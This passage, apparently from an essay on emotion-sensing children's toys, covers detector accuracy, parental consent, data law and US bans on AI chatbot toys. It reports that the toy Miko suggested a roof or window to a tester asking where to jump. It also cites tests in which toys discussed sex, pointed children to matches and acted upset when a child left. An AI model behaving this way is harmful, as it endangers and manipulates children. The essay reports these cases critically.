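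The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented case | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| The detector catches every child at risk | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of the other children, not 10% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10% of the children are at risk, not 1% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| A person checks every alarm and judges 90% of them correctly | 81 | 99 | 45% |

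The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends mostly on how rarely it flags children who are not at risk and how common the danger is among the children it monitors. That share would therefore be much higher for a device used by children whom doctors already know to be self-harming than for the same device sold in a toy shop. Catching more of the children at risk hardly raises the share.

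McStay and Rosner base their warning on the weakness of emotion labels. The arithmetic strengthens it, because most alarms could be false even with a detector far better than the evidence suggests is possible. If the toy checked every week and its errors were independent, about 65 per cent of children not at risk would set off at least one false alarm within ten weeks. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on the same children, who would then come under suspicion repeatedly.

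Human review would remove most of the false alarms, but someone would have to examine intimate data about 1,080 children, 990 of whom were not at risk. In the invented case, the reviewer would also dismiss nine of the real alarms.

A child's own words could change the case for reporting more than a better sensor would. The survey question mentioned faces, voices, heart rates and other bodily data, but a child might tell a chatbot toy that someone is hitting them. That is much stronger evidence than a racing pulse, although young children also say such things in pretend play and the toy's speech recognition may make mistakes. Parents' support for reporting based on bodily data may not extend to reporting based on what a child tells a toy.

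Toys can also fail to recognise obvious danger. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) describes a tester who told the robot Miko that they liked jumping from high things and asked where else they could jump from. Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. State senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill, cites the exchange to argue that such toys can't tell when a child wants to hurt themselves. The tester expressed no such wish, so the example shows a toy failing to recognise an ordinary physical hazard. A company whose toy can't recognise such a hazard is not ready to judge which children are self-harming.

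The question also combined situations that call for different responses. A parent is often the right person to tell about a child's distress, and can check a false alarm by talking to the child. When a company suspects abuse, the parent may be responsible, so the company would have to go to the authorities without asking the family first. Few parents seem likely to trust it with that decision. In a survey of families across the European Union, Common Sense Media (2026) found that only 8 per cent of parents were confident that AI companies were prioritising teenagers' safety. Distrust can be a reason to impose a duty on companies, but this duty would also let them decide which families to report.

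## Setting the terms: packaging, consent, data limits and law

McStay and Rosner conclude that if companies are going to sell emotoys at scale, the packaging should state what data the toys collect. They call this on-box notification. They did not ask for a ban. The other terms that they and their interviewees discussed apply later, when a parent sets up the toy and while the child plays with it.

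### Before the sale

Josh Golin, who campaigns against marketing to children, didn't believe that parents give informed consent to connected toys, because companies usually ask for it through an app after someone has paid for the toy and the child has seen it. Refusing at that point means taking away something the child is already excited about. Golin wanted stark, clear language at the point of sale, but he expected the industry to fight this "tooth and nail", since few people would buy a doll with a warning on the box that Mattel's employees might listen to what their child said.

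The legal researcher Valerie Verdoodt doubted that consent could begin in a shop. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which the UK kept in its own version, requires companies to give people more information than they have time to read in a shop. This is a good objection to printing a whole privacy policy on the box, but not to a short notice. Stephen Balkam wanted a few plain words on the front, not a "14-page privacy policy". The full text can go online. McStay and Rosner note that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, already expects buyers to be able to read it there before they pay.

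The regulator's 2020 code on children's data also calls for the packaging of a connected toy to show clearly that the toy processes personal data, so on-box notification was less new in the UK than the article suggests. McStay and Rosner add a focus on emotion, which matters because a buyer may guess that a talking bear records speech but not that it infers moods.

They also rely on their survey, which asked parents to rank seven ways of learning what data a toy collects. They published the percentage of parents who gave each rank but no averages, so the averages below are calculated here from those percentages. The best possible score is 1.

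| Way of informing parents | Ranked first | Ranked in the top three | Ranked sixth or seventh | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the box | 30% | 55% | 27% | 3.43 |
| Terms the parent must read before the toy will work | 17% | 55% | 17% | 3.48 |
| A phone message when the toy collects a new type of data | 17% | 50% | 19% | 3.59 |
| Periodic reminders on a phone | 11% | 42% | 29% | 4.09 |
| An app after unboxing | 8% | 35% | 28% | 4.25 |
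| A cartoon or video | 7% | 30% | 36% | 4.55 |
| Signs in the shop | 11% | 35% | 43% | 4.55 |

Parents ranked the packaging option first clearly more often than any other, but its average rank is almost the same as that of compulsory terms, and the difference is too small to be reliable in a sample of 1,000. Parents also disagreed more about packaging, with over a quarter ranking it sixth or seventh. McStay and Rosner acknowledge that no option was strongly preferred and that parents may have tired of ranking.

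The high score for compulsory terms fits poorly with Golin's argument, because those terms would normally appear after the purchase, when he thinks it is too late. The case for a notice on the box therefore depends more on his reasoning about timing than on what parents said they wanted. A toy can also come with both a notice on the box and terms on the phone.

A printed notice has practical limits. Someone who buys online may not see the box until it arrives, so the same words need to be on the product page. A grandparent may buy the toy as a gift, leaving the parent to face the situation Golin described without having seen the notice. Software can also change after the sale, as Cozmo's did. The phone message about new types of data, which parents ranked almost as highly as the notice on the box, would address such changes.

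### When a parent sets up the toy

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, the public interest or the company's own legitimate interests. In principle, a toymaker could process a child's emotion data without anyone's consent, but Verdoodt thought consent was the only ground available in practice. A company that relied on its legitimate interests would have to weigh them against the child's interests, which count for more than an adult's would.

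Damian Clifford, a legal specialist in emotional AI, was less sure that consent would work. The GDPR requires people to give it freely, and he doubted that they do. He also thought a company could rely on its contract with the customer instead of consent if emotion sensing is built into what the toy does. The company could argue that it needs the data to provide what the customer paid for.

One practical test of free consent is whether the toy still works after the parent refuses mood sensing. The parent has a real choice if a bear can still play songs and tell stories with the sensing off, but if it won't switch on, they must either accept the sensing or return the bear.

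The GDPR sets 16 as the age at which children can consent to online services themselves, but lets countries lower it to 13. Eva Lievens and Ingrida Milkaite, specialists in children's rights, found that governments rarely cited child development to explain their choice. Some pointed to American law or to a neighbouring country. The age limit matters for a teenager's mood-tracking watch but hardly at all for a teddy bear, since a four-year-old is too young to consent in any of these countries and a parent has to decide.

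The law also has to be enforceable against manufacturers outside the EU. The GDPR applies to any company that offers goods to people in the EU, wherever the company is based, but Lievens worried about toys from the United States and China that don't meet its requirements. A regulator can fine a large company with a European office much more easily than a small seller on an online marketplace.

### While the child uses it

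Verdoodt advised designers to collect as little data as possible and not to sell or commercialise it. Golin also wanted limits on storage, arguing that neither the child nor the parent gains anything when a company keeps a recording. These limits protect children better than consent does, because they still work when a tired parent agrees to everything. They are also the most direct remedy for generational unfairness, since nobody can use a deleted record against the child later.

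Limits on data don't prevent sales tactics that play on parents' guilt. A company could advertise a mood tracker with the slogan "Don't miss the moment she needs you" without processing any child's data. Stopping such tactics is mainly a job for consumer protection law.

Their last proposal is to teach data literacy through unboxing videos, in which presenters open and try out new products. Because children like these videos, McStay and Rosner suggest that prominent YouTubers could use them to explain what emotoys do with data. But the videos are often a form of toy marketing, and a presenter who depends on toy companies for products or payment has little reason to dwell on the companies' data practices. The videos might help a ten-year-old ask better questions, but they can't do much to protect a four-year-old, since McStay and Rosner say elsewhere in the article that understanding and disputing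 how a machine categorises emotions is an impossible standard for young children.

### Enforcement or new law?

The legal experts in the study did not think emotion data needed its own law. Clifford said that new laws tended to contradict existing ones and that "what we need at the moment is some enforcement". Lievens noted that the law already gives special protection to biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour.

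That protection may be narrower than it sounds. McStay (2020), in *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life*, points out that the GDPR defines biometric data by whether it can identify a person, and never mentions emotions. A toy that analyses a child's voice for a tremble isn't identifying the child, so its mood labels may not get the stricter protection. Clifford himself wanted regulators to clarify when emotion data counts as sensitive. A proposed EU regulation on electronic privacy described emotions as highly sensitive, but only in its preamble, and the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

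In earlier work, McStay argued for a class of privacy protection based on how intimate data is, whether or not it identifies anyone. His main examples in 2020 were public places, such as stations with advertising screens that read the mood of a crowd. But when a child uses a toy at home, the parent's account usually links the data to that child, so ordinary data protection law applies.

But a toy company could also remove the names and study its customers as a group. If it learned that five-year-olds are saddest on Sunday evenings and advertised then, it would be exploiting children's feelings without identifying any child. McStay cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who compares most people to sardines and says the law has to protect the whole shoal because that is what the net is meant to catch.

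In November 2020 McStay, Rosner and two colleagues commented on a draft from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and went further than their interviewees had. Their submission, which McStay summarises in *UN Committee on the Rights of the Child*, described existing law as probably not comprehensive enough and proposed that policymakers consider banning the use of children's emotion data to market to them or their parents. The article that followed in March 2021 reports the experts' preference for enforcement and doesn't recommend such a ban. The two positions are compatible if regulators enforce existing law on most uses and legislators ban the worst one, but the article alone gives a milder impression of what McStay and Rosner thought necessary.

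The committee adopted its final text in 2021. Bangor University's *UN Committee on the Rights of the Child*, an entry prepared for the UK's next national assessment of university research, records McStay's view that sections 17, 63 and 64 "seem to have taken this onboard". According to the entry, theirs was the only submission to focus on emotions.

Those section numbers don't match the official text, the Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021). Paragraph 17 is about listening to children when making policy, 63 is about religion and belief, and 64 is about meeting and associating with others. The relevant passages are elsewhere:

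- Paragraph 42 calls on governments to prohibit the use of "emotional analytics" to promote products to children, directly or indirectly.
- Paragraph 62 encourages rules against practices that manipulate children's freedom of thought, with emotional analytics as an example.
- Paragraph 68 lists emotions among the kinds of data that privacy protects.

The final text therefore agrees with the submission and is firmer on marketing, since it calls for a ban instead of suggesting that policymakers consider one. This doesn't prove that the submission influenced the text, which would require showing that the wording on emotions was missing from the draft and was added after the submission.

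Paragraph 62 goes further still, with a recommendation that governments ensure automated systems are not used to influence children's behaviour or emotions. Taken literally, this would rule out the toy that Lievens imagined comforting a lonely child in hospital. General comments are authoritative guidance on the Convention, but they don't bind governments as a treaty does, and the United States hasn't ratified the Convention.

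### What the law covers in late 2026

According to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026), New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys on 24 November, and it takes effect on 22 February 2027. Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, reports that the moratorium covers toys marketed to children aged 12 and under, whether in shops or online.

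The amended bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), prohibits making, distributing or selling these toys in the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was hurt. The prohibition applies to everyone, but the attorney general can sue only an "operator", the person or business that operates or provides the AI in the toy. A shop that only stocks the toy might argue that it isn't an operator.

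The ban depends on how the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an "AI companion". The definition mentions emotion recognition, but it covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The ban would therefore probably not cover a toy that silently labels a child's mood, but it would cover one that remembers the child and asks about their day to build a friendship. A company might escape the ban by removing one of these three features, for example by programming the toy never to bring up feelings first.

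The bill's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, said in the New York State Senate announcement that the ban would give experts time to study the toys' effects on children. The version that the Senate first printed in March 2026 required four state offices to report within four years on matters including emotional attachment, data retention and tools that give parents insights into a child's personality. The amended text does not require a study, so the state will have no legal duty to find out whether it should allow the toys after the five-year ban.

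Gounardes may not have been waiting for evidence. Route Fifty's *New York lawmaker wants moratorium on sale of AI chatbot-enabled kids’ toys* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "no way in hell" that a teddy bear or Barbie doll should have a chatbot in it, which is an argument for a permanent ban.

Giella (2026), in *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*, quotes Hochul's warning that chatbots "disguised as toys" could manipulate children's feelings and put their privacy at risk. Her office cited a consumer group's tests in which some toys discussed sex, told children where to find matches and acted upset when a child had to leave. McStay and Rosner's interviewees feared this last kind of pressure in 2019. Hochul also advised parents to look beyond the packaging and find out what information a toy's AI collects. On-box notification would put similar information on the packaging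 itself.

The Toy Association, the American industry group, opposes moratoriums and favours study. It says it is writing safety guidelines. New York's original bill weakens the association's position because it combined study with a pause. The best argument against the ban is that it treats every conversational toy alike, including one that a hospital might want. The law Hochul signed in October takes a narrower approach. Yanes (2026) reports in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* that it makes companies block harmful chatbot features for users under 18, including pretending to be a friend.

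California has a similar moratorium. The Dispute Index, citing The Epoch Times, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 and that it will run for four years from 1 January 2027. While the bill, SB 867, was still before the legislature, the Canadian Toy Association's *ai companion chatbot legislation update* described it as covering toys for anyone under 18, a much wider age range than New York's.

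The EU regulates emotion sensing more than conversation. Its AI Act of 2024 bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it classes such systems as high-risk, which must meet requirements for testing, documentation and accuracy that take effect in stages. It also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm. But its definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or tone of voice, so a chatbot toy that responds to the words "I'm sad" falls outside it. New York's ban has nearly the opposite gap, since it covers many toys that talk about feelings but probably not those that only detect them.

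The EU adopted a new toy safety regulation in 2025. From August 2030, it will require manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health when they assess digital toys, but it doesn't ban emotion sensing. The UK has no specific law on emotoys and relies on its version of the GDPR and the regulator's children's code. Under the code, profiling should be off by default unless there is a compelling reason for it.

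McStay also chaired the group behind IEEE 7014.1-2026, an international engineering body's standard on emulated empathy, which means AI that behaves as though it understood a person's feelings. A toymaker can use the standard to design a better product, but doesn't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires it.

### Applying the terms to a bear

A hypothetical toy bear for children aged three to seven has a microphone and a classifier that labels the child's tone of voice as happy, sad, angry or calm. It doesn't talk. Every Sunday it sends the parents a count of each mood.

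A notice on the box might read: "This bear records your child's voice, guesses their mood and sends you a weekly report." A parent in a shop can then put the bear back before their child sees it. Being able to turn off the mood sensing at set-up also gives the parent a real choice, because they can still use the toy as an ordinary bear.

Parental consent doesn't protect the child from the parent, who both agrees to the report and receives it. Under *General comment No. 25*, parents' monitoring should be proportionate and take account of the child's growing capacities, and the UK code says the child should get an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring them. A light on the bear's chest would count as such a sign, but a four-year-old may not understand it, and a seven-year-old who does may stop confiding in the bear.

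Data limits would do the most to protect the child. If the bear processes speech itself, deletes each recording at once and deletes the labels after sending the report, the company has no record to sell, lose or pass to a university fifteen years later. The parents could still save the reports. A ban on marketing with emotion data would stop the company from advertising a "calming" accessory after the child has a bad week, and rules against guilt-based selling would stop it from telling parents they had overlooked their child's sadness.

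The bear is probably legal in New York because it holds no conversation. In the EU it counts as emotion recognition because it analyses the voice, so a nursery school couldn't use it without a medical or safety reason, but a family could.

None of these terms makes the report accurate. In an invented example, the bear takes 100 readings a week, and the child is sad in 10 of them. The bear detects half of the sad moments and wrongly labels a tenth of the others as sad, so it reports 14 sad moments, of which 5 are real. The next week, the child is sad in 20 readings, and the bear reports 18, of which 10 are real. The child was sad twice as often, but the bear's count rose by less than a third, which could easily happen by chance alone.

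The notice McStay and Rosner propose would cover what data the bear collects, but not how often its guesses are wrong. The EU's high-risk rules would require the manufacturer to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Those instructions are usually inside the box, so a parent would again learn the accuracy only after buying the toy.
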